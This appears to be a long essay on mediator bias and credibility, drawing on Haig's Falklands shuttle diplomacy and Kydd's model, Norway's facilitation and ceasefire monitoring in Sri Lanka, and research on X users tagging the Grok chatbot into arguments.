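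*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) quotes Haig's memoir, where he admitted that his "sympathy was with the British" but said he tried to act impartially because an honest broker must be neutral. The Argentines doubted his impartiality from the start. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1982) for 10 April, the president, General Leopoldo Galtieri, objected that the Americans were giving Britain intelligence and letting it use Ascension Island for supplies. Haig personally guaranteed that the intelligence claim was false. Later in the meeting, he said that American naval intelligence expected British submarines to start attacking ships around the islands on Monday morning. Galtieri replied that this was for Thatcher to worry about.

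In his memoir, which Time excerpted, Haig recalled that during the same visit he sent General Vernon Walters to tell Galtieri privately, in Spanish, that Britain would fight if the talks failed and that the United States would support it. Haig remembered Galtieri answering, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight."

Haig returned to Buenos Aires a week later. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1982) for 17 April, he told the junta that some Argentines saw the Americans as Britain's agents and that "nothing could be further from the truth". In the same meeting he said that a war would inevitably push the United States towards Britain. He may have meant both statements, but the second gave the junta good reason to doubt the first.

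When the talks stalled, Haig tried a trick, which he describes in *Alexander Haig*. Britain had told him nothing about its military plans, but the Argentines assumed that he knew them. He telephoned the White House on an open line, expecting the Argentines to listen in, and said in a confidential tone that British military action was imminent. New Argentine proposals reached his hotel at two in the morning. By 19 April he had a draft agreement, under which both sides would withdraw their forces and negotiate until the end of the year. As he boarded his plane, the Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, handed him a written demand that the negotiations end with recognition of Argentine sovereignty. British troops landed on the islands on 21 May, and the Argentine force surrendered in June.

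The junta dismissed a warning that Haig sent it directly, then responded to one it believed it had overheard. If Haig was right that the call prompted the proposals, the junta doubted his motives for telling it things more than it doubted what he knew. But this is his own account, and the timing may have been a coincidence.

The junta's disbelief that Britain would fight only partly explains why the mediation failed. Haig complained that the junta needed the consent of every senior commander, and Galtieri told him, "If I lay it all on the line, I won't be here." A government in that position might have refused to compromise even if it had been certain of war. The junta had also seen the British fleet set out, which was much stronger evidence than anything Haig could say. Costa Méndez was still surprised that Britain would fight over "these few rocky islands", so he might have doubted a warning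 from anybody.

### Why a mediator who wants peace has reason to exaggerate

Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, used the Falklands case to introduce a mathematical model of when a mediator's warning is believable. The model has three players. The first, like Argentina after the invasion, already holds what it wants and would rather keep it than fight. The second, like Britain, may or may not be willing to fight to change the situation. The third, the mediator, has some information about whether the second is willing to fight but may be wrong.

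Events happen in this order:

1. Britain learns how costly a war would be for it. Argentina knows only the range of possible costs.
2. The mediator receives a clue about whether Britain's costs are high or low.
3. She tells Argentina either that Britain will probably fight or that it probably won't. Nothing forces her to tell the truth, and talking costs her nothing.
4. Argentina proposes a division of whatever is in dispute.
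5. Britain accepts the proposal or goes to war.

Kydd illustrates this with values that are not estimates for the real crisis. Suppose the islands are worth 100 points, and Argentina holds 60 of them when the talks begin. Argentina has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war. War would do it 30 points of damage, and would do Britain anywhere from 0 to 40, with every value equally likely. Britain would therefore get 60 points from a war on average, minus the damage, compared with 40 from leaving things as they are. It will fight rather than accept the existing division if its damage would be below 20 points, which has an even chance of being true. The mediator's clue is right 60 per cent of the time.

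If Argentina believes the mediator, it offers Britain about 58 points after a warning and 50 after a reassurance. A larger offer satisfies Britain in more cases, so a warning always makes war less likely. Kydd's formulas give these risks of war:

| The mediator's clue | She says Britain probably won't fight | She says Britain probably will fight |
|---|---|---|
| Britain probably won't fight | 20% | 3% |
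| Britain probably will fight | 30% | 5% |

A mediator who has no preference about the division and only wants to avoid a war does best to warn Argentina whatever her clue was. In the top row, telling the truth would raise the risk of war from 3 to 20 per cent. Argentina can work out that she would give the warning anyway, so it learns nothing from it and offers 55 points, as it would have done without a mediator.

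A mediator who favours Britain has the same problem, since she wants a large Argentine concession as well as peace. Haig could have been in either position, because he wanted to prevent a war and sympathised with Britain, which would gain if Argentina withdrew. His warning was true, but he would have had the same reasons to give it if it had been false.

### How much bias makes a warning believable

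Argentina can believe a mediator's warning that Britain will fight if the mediator is also willing to say that Britain won't fight when she thinks so. She will tell Argentina that Britain won't fight only if she cares enough about what Argentina keeps to accept some extra risk of war.

Suppose that the mediator would lose 30 points if there were a war, and that her clue suggests Britain won't fight. Compared with a false warning, an honest reassurance increases Argentina's expected share by about 6.4 points. It also raises the risk of war by about 17 percentage points, so she loses about 5 points on average. She will be honest if each point for Argentina is worth at least 0.78 of a point to her, because 0.78 times 6.4 is about 5.

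There is also an upper limit on how much the mediator can favor Argentina and still be honest. If her clue suggests that Britain will fight, falsely reassuring Argentina would raise its expected share by about 5.4 points, but she would lose 7.5 points from the added risk of war. She will warn Argentina honestly as long as she values each Argentine point at no more than about 1.38. Above that, she would encourage Argentina to hold firm even when Argentina, knowing what she knew, would rather concede.

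In this example, Argentina can believe a mediator who cares about its share roughly as much as it does, but not one who is only mildly sympathetic. The two limits also depend on how much the mediator dreads war. If a war lowered her payoff by only 15 points, the limits would fall by half, to about 0.39 and 0.69. Argentina could then no longer believe a mediator who cared about the islands as much as it did, because she would be too eager to hold out.

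Kydd contrasts Haig with Viktor Chernomyrdin, the Russian envoy who went to Belgrade in June 1999, when NATO was bombing Serbia over its treatment of the Kosovo Albanians. The Russians told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Russia was known to sympathise with Serbia and had no obvious reason to exaggerate NATO's determination.

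The comparison supports the model less than it might seem to. Serbia had endured more than two months of bombing by then, whereas Haig was warning Argentina about a fleet that had not yet arrived. Kydd himself cites a rival account in which Russia no longer shared Milosevic's aims and the threat of invasion mattered little. If that account is right, Milosevic may have given in because he had lost his main supporter.

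In *Which Side Are You On?* (2002), an earlier version of the article, Kydd argued that NATO sought a mediator who preferred its opponent, Serbia, because only such a mediator could convince Serbia that NATO was serious. He added that even a side that is bluffing may accept a mediator biased against it if refusing would look like weakness.

By the same reasoning, Haig was better placed to warn London than Buenos Aires. A State Department cable (1982) shows that on 18 April he told the British it would be "a serious mistake" to assume that the junta was not prepared to fight. Earlier that month, talking points for his meeting with Thatcher had described Galtieri as "not committed to fight", according to a summary in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands* (2015). Someone who also passes on reassuring news is easier to believe when he gives a warning.

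Britain needed a friend of Argentina to deliver its message. Galtieri had named Peru and Bolivia as supporters, but neither could claim to know the British government as well as Haig did. Kydd thinks good mediators are rare because people usually get to know a government well by working closely with it, which often leads them to share its point of view.

### Objections to the model

Kydd's conclusion that an unbiased mediator won't be believed assumes that the mediator cares only about the present crisis. A professional mediator who gives false warnings may lose future work when the other side turns out to be bluffing, so she might tell the truth even if a lie would make this war less likely. Her reputation is at less risk if a false warning succeeds, because Argentina makes the concession and never finds out whether Britain would have fought.

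In *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution*, Salamanca makes a related change to the model by having the mediator commit in advance to a rule, known to both sides, for what she will pass on. She is assumed to be trustworthy, and in most cases her bias does not affect the result. This model may suit an institution with published procedures, but it is harder to apply to a foreign minister who stages telephone calls.

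Salamanca also doubts that a mediator who had not first talked to the British would know more about Britain than Argentina did. His point fits Haig's admission that Britain had not shared its military plans. If Haig's information came mainly from Thatcher's government, Argentina had to wonder whether she was honest, as well as whether he was. Kydd accepts that a government has good reason to bluff to a mediator, but replies that states have other sources of information, including spies.

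Other models give different results. Salamanca reports that Robert Rauchhaus found biased and impartial mediators both effective, but impartial ones more so, while Alastair Smith and Allan Stam found that biased mediators don't work. Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of bias. Kydd calls a mediator biased if she shares one side's order of preferences, but Rauchhaus does so only if she wants a more extreme outcome than either side wants. Kydd's later work on trust-building (2006) leaves more room for mediators without a favourite, but it deals with a different problem, whether each side can trust the other to cooperate.

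Kydd's first model covers only warnings about a side's willingness to fight. Mediators also carry messages, draft proposals and arrange meetings, and none of this requires bias. Salamanca cites Burcu Savun's observation that scholars disagree about bias partly because they use "mediation" to describe such different activities.

The older case for biased mediators relies on influence more than on information. Saadia Touval and William Zartman, whom Kydd discusses, argued that mediators between states are seldom indifferent to the terms and that parties accept them for their leverage. Carnevale and Choi explain that the favoured side may concede to preserve the relationship, and the other side may concede to win the mediator's goodwill. They cite Henry Kissinger, who got Israel to give up oilfields in Sinai by promising that America would supply oil if Israel ran short. They also mention a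 US management negotiator who accepted a pro-labour mediator because the mediator seemed more able to move a stubborn union.

### What the statistics can show

Statistical studies give some support to the idea that biased mediators can be effective. Kydd cites Christopher Gelpi's study of crises between 1918 and 1988, in which the side challenging the status quo did worse when the mediator was its ally. This fits the idea that mediators can get concessions from their own allies, but many of these mediators were great powers, which could also threaten or reward an ally. Kydd also cites a study by Patrick Regan, who found that conflicts with neutral interventions lasted longer than those with biased ones, although interventions include more than mediation.

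According to Salamanca, Isak Svensson found that in civil wars, mediators biased towards the government were effective but those biased towards the rebels had no significant effect. This is consistent with Kydd's model if the government is usually the side that needs persuading to make concessions. Svensson also argues that biased mediators can succeed because they will make sure a settlement protects their own side. An impartial mediator finds it harder to offer a believable guarantee.

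These results may partly reflect which mediators take on which conflicts. A powerful state with a friend in the war can choose to step in when it thinks a deal is close, or when its friend is ready to listen. Neutral organisations may be left with the conflicts that nobody else wants to mediate. Those wars would last longer whoever mediated them, making neutral mediators look less effective than they are. The opposite bias is also possible if great powers get involved mainly in the most dangerous crises.

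Researchers can adjust for known differences between conflicts, such as the number of deaths or the strength of the rebels. But they cannot easily measure how ready each side was to settle, which probably affects both who mediates and whether the mediation succeeds. Nobody can assign mediators to wars at random, so psychologists have tried to study the question in laboratories.

### Experiments on ties and conduct

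Experimenters can vary a mediator's general alignment (her ties) separately from her overt support (the favour she shows during the talks). This lets them find out whether people mind her ties or only what she does.

Wittmer, Carnevale and Walker (1991), in *General Alignment and Overt Support in Biased Mediation*, gave participants in a negotiation a mediator who benefited either when the participant did well or when the participant did badly. The mediator then recommended an outcome that was favourable to the participant, even-handed or unfavourable. Participants distrusted a favourable recommendation from a mediator whose interests were opposed to theirs, and they rated that mediator as less acceptable. Wittmer and colleagues called this the "Trojan horse effect". The results also suggested that people take an unfavourable recommendation better from a mediator on their side.

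Haig may have met a Trojan horse effect in Buenos Aires, with the Argentines suspicious of favourable statements because they came from Britain's closest ally. On 10 April he told Galtieri that sovereignty would ultimately go to Argentina, and a week later he told the junta that everyone understood the islands would return to Argentina. The Argentines still insisted on having sovereignty in writing. Their distrust of Britain would also explain this, since they told Haig that after 150 years of frustration they could not trust the British to hand the islands over.

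Conlon and Ross (1993), in *The Effects of Partisan 3rd Parties on Negotiator Behavior and Outcome Perceptions*, found that a third party's ties to a negotiator's opponent can be an advantage. In two experiments, they told negotiators beforehand that the third party was connected with their own side or with their opponent's. The third party later imposed a settlement that favoured the negotiator to varying degrees. Negotiators who thought the third party was tied to their opponent expected less, which made agreement more likely. They were also more satisfied with the outcome and the third party than those who had expected the third party to help them.

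This seems to conflict with Wittmer's result, but the third parties in the two experiments had different powers. People can reject a mediator's recommendation, so they have reason to ask what the mediator wants from them. Once an arbitrator has imposed a settlement, people may simply compare it with what they expected. They may then be pleased by a fair settlement from an arbitrator they thought was hostile, and disappointed by one from an arbitrator they thought was friendly. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

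Carnevale and Choi describe a later laboratory study by Carnevale and Sharon Arad, in which students negotiated through a computer program they believed was a mediator. The students saw the mediator as fairest when its suggestions were even-handed, and its behaviour mattered more than its initial alignment. When participants expected the mediator to be against them, it gained acceptance by making clearly even-handed proposals. The researchers called this a "fairness pays" effect.

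These students had no stake in the conflict beyond the exercise. Arad and Carnevale (1994), in *Partisanship Effects in Judgments of Fairness and Trust in Third Parties*, chose a dispute that some participants already cared about, the future of Jerusalem. They asked pro-Israeli and neutral participants to evaluate either a pro-Israeli proposal or an even-handed one. They described the proposal's source as pro-Israeli, pro-Palestinian, neutral or of unknown views. According to *From the Field to the Laboratory*, by Putnam, Olekalns and colleagues, the first three sources were the president of the American Jewish Congress, the president of the Arab League and the Swiss prime minister.

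Neutral participants judged the third party by whether its proposal was even-handed, while pro-Israeli participants judged it by whether the proposal favoured Israel. The pro-Israeli participants also trusted the pro-Israeli source whatever it proposed, and when the proposal was even-handed they trusted it more than they trusted the pro-Palestinian source. This is close to Kydd's prediction that people will accept unwelcome advice from a friend. It also suggests that fairness helps a third party less when people feel strongly about the dispute, because they may take an even-handed proposal as a sign of bias.

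The study had no pro-Palestinian participants, so it does not show whether a single mediator could have satisfied both sides. All these experiments measured reactions to brief negotiations or written proposals. They show that a mediator's tie to one side changes how people interpret the mediator's conduct, but not how long this effect lasts when the parties work with the mediator for weeks, as the junta did with Haig.

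### When a known tie can be borne

A party can accept a mediator with ties to its opponent if it doesn't have to rely much on the mediator's word. It can read a written offer for itself, and it can judge whether the mediator is able and willing to pay promised aid. Argentina had good reason to deal with Haig on this basis because he, unlike Peru, could put pressure on London. Galtieri told Haig on 17 April that he inspired great confidence. That may have been politeness, but the junta did urge him to stay and keep trying.

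A mediator's tie to one side does the most damage when he asks the other side for a concession based on something it cannot check. Haig wanted Argentina to withdraw because Britain would otherwise fight, and Argentina had no independent way to test his opinion of Thatcher's resolve. He lost credibility on this subject, but he could still carry messages and draft terms, and a party may go on accepting a mediator for such work while ignoring his advice.

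A mediator's ties to one side are also easier for the other side to deal with if the mediator admits them. The junta could have allowed for American ties to Britain if Haig had said only that his country would side with Britain in a war but wanted to prevent one. But he also denied that the Americans were acting as Britain's agents, so each new sign of American help for Britain made him look less honest. A party can prepare for a tie it knows about from the start. It has less chance to do so if it infers bias later from a mediator's lopsided findings, as happened when Norway monitored the ceasefire in Sri Lanka.

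Even-handed conduct can win back some trust, but the side that expects to lose has to see it. Two mediators may manage this better than one. Carnevale and Choi discuss the 1998 talks on Korea, where the United States and China, each close to one of the two Koreas, acted in effect as joint mediators. Each side had a friend who could deliver bad news and watch the other mediator. This resembles arbitration in which each party appoints an arbitrator, and it depends on the two mediators wanting roughly the same result.

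The other remedy is for the mediator to offer evidence instead of its word. According to The Herald, Haig told the British ambassador in Washington on 21 April that he intended to warn the junta that British troops would land on South Georgia, another island Argentina had taken. The junta could have checked this within days. But the warning would have put the troops in danger, and Haig might have lost the confidence of the British.

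## Norway as facilitator and ceasefire monitor in Sri Lanka

Both sides in Sri Lanka's civil war asked Norway for help. Norway was allied with neither, whereas the United States had entered the Falklands crisis as a known ally of one side. The Sri Lankan government, which relied mainly on the Sinhalese majority, was fighting the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (the Tamil Tigers), an armed group that wanted a separate state for the Tamil minority.

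Sørbø, Goodhand and colleagues (2011) wrote *Pawns of Peace*, an evaluation of Norway's peace efforts in Sri Lanka, for the Norwegian aid agency Norad. They had full access to the Norwegian foreign ministry's archives, but they could not interview the Sri Lankan government of the time or the Tigers' senior leaders, who were dead. So they had better evidence of what Norway was thinking than of how the two sides saw Norway.

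### One country, two invitations

President Chandrika Kumaratunga asked the Tigers which countries they would accept, and they listed five. She invited Norway in May 1999, passing over Britain and Canada because those two might have stronger interests and more leverage. The Tigers, however, wanted a powerful mediator, and they accepted Norway because a state carried more weight than a charity or a private go-between.

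Norwegian officials called themselves facilitators, but they also helped draft agreements, brought in experts on federalism and put diplomatic pressure on both sides. In 2001 Kumaratunga demanded that Norway remove Erik Solheim, the politician who dealt mainly with the Tigers. The Tigers objected to the government choosing the mediators. Norway kept Solheim but put a more senior official above him, and its relations with both sides suffered.

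That December Kumaratunga's rival Ranil Wickremesinghe became prime minister, while she remained president and commander of the armed forces. In February 2002 he and the Tigers signed a ceasefire that Norway had helped negotiate. At his insistence, the Norwegians kept her out of the substantive negotiations. She told the evaluators that she had reminded the Norwegian ambassador, "I'm the President. I invited Norway." The Norwegians replied, correctly, that Wickremesinghe had won the election, but they had lost the goodwill of a president who could still wreck the peace process.

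### Ruling on the truce while keeping the talks alive

The ceasefire created the Sri Lanka Monitoring Mission, which had an average of about 45 unarmed monitors. Both sides and India, the regional power, would have preferred an all-Norwegian mission. Norway saw the danger of being the sole mediator and monitor, so it brought in Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Iceland. But it still appointed the heads of mission and supplied more money and staff than any other country.

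Local committees with members from both sides dealt with complaints first, and the foreign monitors stepped in when a committee could not agree. The head of mission had the final say on what the ceasefire agreement meant, but could not punish anyone who broke it.

The monitors also settled disputes informally. In 2003 soldiers surrounded a group of Tigers north of Trincomalee, a port in the east. The Tigers threatened to kill themselves and the army threatened to attack, but the monitors negotiated a way out. Such mediation needs the trust of both sides, which a ruling can damage. An arbitrator who also mediates has the same difficulty, but the mission had to issue thousands of rulings while the talks were supposed to continue.

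Norway's diplomats needed the Tigers to keep negotiating, so they had good reason not to condemn them in public. Sørbø and colleagues think the silence of the diplomats, the monitors and Wickremesinghe's government gave the impression that the Tigers could do as they liked.

The worst disputes were about the sea. The Tigers had a naval force and relied on ships for supplies. The negotiators had deliberately left the ceasefire vague on naval matters, so the monitors had to decide them. In 2003 the head of mission, Trygve Tellefsen, proposed an area where the Tigers' navy could practise firing. When the Sri Lankan navy reported a suspicious ship, the mission asked the Tigers whether it was theirs. They said no, but the ship turned round and vanished. Facilitators normally ask both sides about a disputed fact, but here the question appeared to have warned the Tigers. Kumaratunga had Tellefsen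 removed.

Three years later another head of mission, Ulf Henricsson, ruled that the Tigers had no rights at sea, and this time they were furious.

### A count of 3,827 to 346

In almost six years the mission received 13,026 complaints and ruled that 4,173 of them were violations. It attributed 3,827 of these, or 92 per cent, to the Tigers and 346 to the government.

A fair monitor could have produced these figures. Child recruitment accounted for 1,743 of the rulings against the Tigers. Human Rights Watch noted that by September 2004 the mission had received only one such complaint against the government and had not upheld it. If only one side recruits children, a monitor who applies the same rule to both will rule against only that side. Without child recruitment, there would still have been 2,084 rulings against the Tigers and 346 against the government. But the Tigers were also extorting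 money from civilians and abducting them, while the army was largely confined to barracks in the early years.

The Tigers' supporters could still find reasons for suspicion. According to *Over three thousand Tiger CFA violations, says SLMM*, an August 2005 report in Sri Lanka's Sunday Times, the monitors had upheld about half of the complaints against the Tigers (3,006 of 5,970) but only about one in eight of those against the security forces (133 of 1,122). Another 815 cases were undecided. The complaints against the security forces may have been weaker or harder to prove, but we can't tell from the totals. To test for bias, someone would have to compare rulings on similar complaints against each side.

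The method of counting violations may also have favoured the government. One of the Tigers' main grievances was that the army occupied large areas of Tamil land as "High Security Zones" around its bases. The ceasefire required soldiers to leave schools, places of worship and other public buildings, but it left the zones in place. The Sri Lanka Army's summary of the mission's rulings listed 44 cases of harassment by the authorities, but only four of occupying private property and two of failing to vacate public buildings. An occupation may count as one violation even if it keeps many families from their homes for years.

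To the Tigers' opponents, the same record could look like proof of leniency. The monitors had found thousands of violations, yet the Tigers went on recruiting children and opening offices in government territory. Human Rights Watch explained that the mission had no executive power, but outsiders can't easily tell a monitor who cannot punish violations from one who does not want to. The monitors had kept the record to protect the truce, but the government later cited the Tigers' repeated violations to justify going back to war, as in the Sri Lankan Embassy in Germany's *Factual Analysis Humanitarian Operation 2006 2009*.

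The monitors did rule against the government when it used force. In April 2006 they called its air strikes "a clear violation", while the military said it had acted in self-defence, according to AFP's *Sri Lankan air strikes violated truce*. If the newspaper's figures from August 2005 are comparable with the final ones, the government's share of recorded violations rose from about 4 per cent before that date to about a fifth after it. This is some evidence that the monitors were responding to events rather than blaming the same side out of habit.

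### How both sides can see bias in the same material

Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American television news about a 1982 massacre in Beirut. Lebanese Christian militiamen had killed civilians in two refugee camps after Israeli forces moved into the area, and much of the coverage was about Israel's responsibility. Of the students, 68 called themselves pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab and 49 neutral or mixed. They rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 as fair. The average rating was 2.9 among pro-Israeli students and 6.7 among pro-Arab students, so each group thought the same programmes favoured the other side.

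The groups disagreed partly about what they had seen. Pro-Israeli students thought that 57 per cent of the references to Israel were unfavourable, while pro-Arab students put the figure at 26 per cent. They also differed over what fair coverage would have been. When the researchers adjusted for the content each student reported, a large gap in perceived bias remained. Ross later explained to The Washington Post that if one person thinks the world is black and another thinks it is white, both will think someone who calls it grey is biased.

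More knowledgeable partisans saw more bias, perhaps because they noticed more of what the programmes had left out. This suggests that publishing more detail may not satisfy a monitor's critics.

The experiment did not establish that the coverage was fair. The neutral students gave it 3.8, which was closer to the pro-Israeli view, although the better-informed neutral students were about midway between the two camps. The effect also seems to require strong feelings. In pilot studies after the 1980 American election, when few participants cared much about either candidate, the researchers found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Scores of later experiments and surveys have found the effect with other topics. Vallone and colleagues thought it would also apply to mediators and arbitrators, but they did not test this.

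Because of this effect, both sides in Sri Lanka would probably have accused even faultless monitors of bias. The effect does not explain why Norway lost support over time, because Sri Lankans had strong feelings about the war from the start. In one series of polls, approval of Norway's efforts started above 50 per cent and fell to about 30 per cent in 2004. Other polls found only 13 per cent in favour of its involvement by 2005. The share who thought the monitoring mission ineffective rose from about 15 per cent to more than half. Events during those years, including the Tigers' continuing ceasefire violations, probably explain more of this decline than a constant tendency to see bias.

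Critics objected to the evaluation for different reasons. Groundviews' *The Norwegian study* (2011) called it useful but "analytically flawed at its very core", and said it reflected a "liberal peace" view of the conflict. TamilNet's *Norway ‘LLRC’ distributes blame, washes hands of victims after ‘victory’* criticized the evaluation for not faulting Norway's failure to warn the world of what the site called genocide.

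### Equal treatment as a position

Norway tried to be impartial by treating the government and the Tigers as equals. The Tigers had fought the army to a stalemate and wanted the talks to reflect that. They also had practical reasons, since a state comes to negotiations with trained diplomats and the protection of international law. The government lifted its ban on the Tigers before the first round of talks. Norway supported the Tigers' peace secretariat and foreign study trips, hoping the group would become a political movement.

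But the war was partly about the Tigers' status. Anyone who saw them as terrorists within a sovereign state could take equal treatment as a concession to them. Even small courtesies caused trouble, such as Solheim addressing the Tigers' chief negotiator as "your Excellency" and being photographed accepting a gift from their leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran. Kumaratunga formally complained about a Norwegian shipment of radio equipment to the Tigers, although the government's own peace secretariat had approved it. An Indian diplomat told the evaluators that people had come to see the Norwegians as "apologists for the LTTE".

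Treating the Tigers as the lesser party would also have meant taking a side, and they would probably have refused to talk. But Norway could have given both parties equal status in the talks and still criticised violations more openly, since equal status does not imply equally good conduct. Sørbø and colleagues recommend that mediators insist from the start on their freedom to speak out about abuses.

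The two-sided format also left out groups without an army. Many Muslims lived in areas the Tigers hoped to govern, and the Tigers had subjected them to violence and extortion. Muslims asked for their own delegation to the talks and did not get one. They could see Norway as partial even if it was scrupulously fair between the government and the Tigers.

### When the inviters changed

In November 2003 President Kumaratunga took control of three ministries, including defence, from Prime Minister Wickremesinghe's government. Norway suspended its work as facilitator until it knew who spoke for the government. After Kumaratunga's alliance won the parliamentary election in April 2004, Norway asked the new government and the Tamil Tigers to confirm in writing that they still wanted its help. Both did, but they could not agree on what to discuss or where to meet.

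Mahinda Rajapaksa won the presidency in November 2005 after criticising the Norwegians during his campaign. In his first speech to parliament he avoided mentioning Norway and suggested that the UN, India or another regional power should facilitate instead. He kept Norway as facilitator because he had no workable alternative. Norway asked for regular meetings with Prabhakaran and an end to the government's attempts to undermine it, and got neither. Norway's invitation to facilitate was still formally in force, but the new president did not share the hopes of those who had issued it.

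In 2006, after the European Union listed them as a terrorist organisation, the Tigers withdrew their invitation to monitors from EU countries and demanded that they leave. The mission lost its Swedes, Danes and Finns, including Henricsson. Norway had brought in these countries partly to make the mission less Norwegian, but relying on them also exposed the mission to EU decisions about the Tigers.

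By the end of that year the two sides were openly at war. Norway offered to withdraw the remaining monitors, but both sides asked it to keep them in place and send more. This request is weak evidence that they trusted Norway, because neither side had to take the blame for ending the truce while the monitors stayed. Some Norwegian officials worried about becoming a "peace alibi". The Sri Lankan government formally ended the ceasefire on 2 January 2008, and the monitors left. It ended Norway's role as facilitator in April 2009, after Tamil demonstrators broke into its embassy in Oslo, and defeated the Tigers the following month.

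### Whether lost trust ended the truce

Norway might have failed even if it had kept everyone's trust. Sørbø and colleagues mainly blame the two sides' aims. The Tigers wanted a separate state in all but name, and Sinhalese politicians would accept only limited self-government within a unitary state. They doubt that different Norwegian tactics would have changed the outcome.

The course of events supports them. When the Tigers suspended the talks in April 2003, they complained about their exclusion from an aid conference in Washington, the army's occupation of Tamil areas and the failure to carry out the ceasefire terms, but not about Norwegian bias. In 2004 they lost thousands of fighters when their eastern commander, known as Karuna, broke away, and this shifted the military balance towards the government. In April 2006 Norwegian envoys met Gotabaya Rajapaksa, the defence secretary and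 the president's brother. He said yes when asked whether force could solve the country's ethnic and political problems.

A Norwegian agency paid for this evaluation, and the conclusion that Norway could have done little is convenient for Norway. But the evaluators also argue that Norway should have left earlier and communicated better with the public, so they were not simply defending it. India's earlier failure as a mediator also supports the conclusion. India had far more power than Norway, and in 1987 it pressed both sides into concessions and sent troops to disarm the Tigers, but it ended up fighting them.

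Norway's loss of standing probably did some damage of its own. Nationalist parties gained from attacking Norway, and Rajapaksa drew on the same resentment in an election he won by less than two percentage points, though the Tigers' decision to stop Tamils from voting may have affected the result more. If distrust of Norway had been the main obstacle, the two sides could have looked seriously for another mediator. Instead, they kept Norway in place while they prepared for war.

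## Grok called into arguments on X

Norway came to Sri Lanka at the request of both sides, but on the social media platform X, one person can bring the chatbot Grok into an argument without asking the other. Grok is made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X, which Musk also controls. Since March 2025, users have been able to write "@grok" in a reply to a post, often asking "is this true?", and get a public answer in the same thread.

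### What the other party sees

Suppose Ana posts that crime in her city has doubled, and Ben replies by tagging Grok and asking if this is true. Grok's answer appears under Ben's question, where everyone reading the thread can see it. Ana did not agree to involve Grok and had no chance to show her evidence first. She can dispute the answer or tag Grok herself, but only after the verdict is public. Ben could instead have used X's button that explains a post in a private chat.

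Ben is in a similar position to the couple who asked a contractor whether their counterclaim was any good, except that Ana sees the reply. He has also asked for something like a ruling, and other readers may treat the answer as one.

Ana and Ben may not have equal access to Grok either. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) found that Grok replied to only about 62 per cent of the posts that tagged it. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that by October 2026 X was limiting replies to paying subscribers when demand was high. If only Ben subscribed, he might be able to call on Grok at a busy time when Ana could not.

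### What people want from it

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 requests and replies posted between 7 March and 28 May 2025. About 80 per cent of the requests were replies in existing threads, so people mostly called on Grok to deal with someone else's post. A language model classed 37 per cent of the requests as seeking information, 18 per cent as trying to verify a claim and 12.5 per cent as debate, where users challenged a view or looked for supporting arguments. Three quarters of users tagged Grok only once. Those who came back used it for debate nearly twice as often as one-time users did.

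Mei and colleagues studied 41,735 English-language interactions from 15 August to 17 November 2025. They read about a thousand of them in their full threads, defined ten roles that Grok played, and had a language model assign one role to each interaction. Five of the roles matter most for disputes.

| Role | Share of interactions | What the user is doing |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 34.6% | Asking for information, such as the name of a song |
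| Advocate | 19.4% | Looking for support, often against another user |
| Adversary | 12.2% | Arguing with Grok after it took a different position |
| Truth arbiter | 11.2% | Asking Grok to decide a disputed claim |
| Stooge | 5% | Attacking Grok as a mouthpiece for Musk, the left or the mainstream media |

Users wanted an advocate considerably more often than an arbiter, so someone in Ana's position has reason to be wary when an opponent tags Grok. The exact shares are less certain because the researchers, who coded interactions by hand, often disagreed about whether a user wanted information or material to use against an opponent, and that distinction separates the two largest groups.

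For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) gathered 182,707 threads from March to early October 2025. National politics, wars and vaccine safety were among the most common topics, and they concluded that users frequently treat Grok as an authoritative arbiter in polarised debates. They based this on the topics and on reading examples, so the count by Mei and colleagues is a better guide to how often people ask for a decision.

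Some questions put to Grok are meant to get it to attack someone. *'Grok, is this true?'* (Paisana, Couraceiro and Vasconcelos, 2026) examined 525 posts that tagged Grok in replies to Portuguese parties and their leaders before the May 2025 election. Only 13 per cent were attempts to learn something, while 31 per cent moralised about a politician or stereotyped a political group. The paper uses the term "argumentation by proxy" for requests worded so that Grok will produce the attack. One user asked who the most lying politician in Portugal was and told Grok to give only the name. If Grok complies, the user can spread the insult without having written it.

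The researchers classed another 47 per cent of the posts as innuendo. This category includes every post whose tone they could not determine, so it probably contains some ordinary questions. Party leaders are also unusual opponents, because they rarely answer the people who reply to them. Two private individuals arguing in a thread might use Grok differently.

### One reply in three roles

Migliarini and colleagues reproduce a short thread about Nigerian politics. A user asked Grok to choose between President Bola Tinubu and his rivals Peter Obi and Atiku Abubakar, strictly on competence, capacity and credibility. Grok narrowly favored Obi, citing his cleaner record. A second user then wrote that anyone who couldn't appreciate "this", apparently meaning Grok's answer, was an enemy of the nation and should be treated as one.

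The first user asked Grok for a decision and got one, so for that person Grok was an arbiter. The second user asked Grok nothing but used its answer against people who disagreed, which made Grok an advocate. Nobody in the thread defended Tinubu, but a supporter of his who read it would have good reason to see Grok as an adversary, because Grok had preferred another candidate and someone was already using its answer to call people like them enemies.

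Grok's answer was fairly cautious, but the second user immediately overstated it. A human mediator who heard one party exaggerate her opinion could correct them right away. Grok usually replies only when addressed, so it would not have objected unless another user had asked it to. A count that assigns each interaction one role, based largely on what the person tagging Grok wanted, also leaves out what the reply meant to everyone else in the thread.

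The question made the problem worse. Whether Obi has a cleaner record than Tinubu is at least partly a matter of fact, but who would make the better president also depends on what a voter cares about. Grok could have compared the three records and left the choice to the user, which would have been closer to a facilitative role and given the second user less to use in the argument.

### Small audiences

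Most of Grok's answers get few views. In the sample that Mei and colleagues collected, half of its replies had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours, and three quarters had no likes. The posts that started the threads had a median of about 39,000 views. A few months earlier, Bobek and colleagues found a median of 44 views per reply. One reason is that users typically tagged Grok hours after a thread began, when most readers had moved on.

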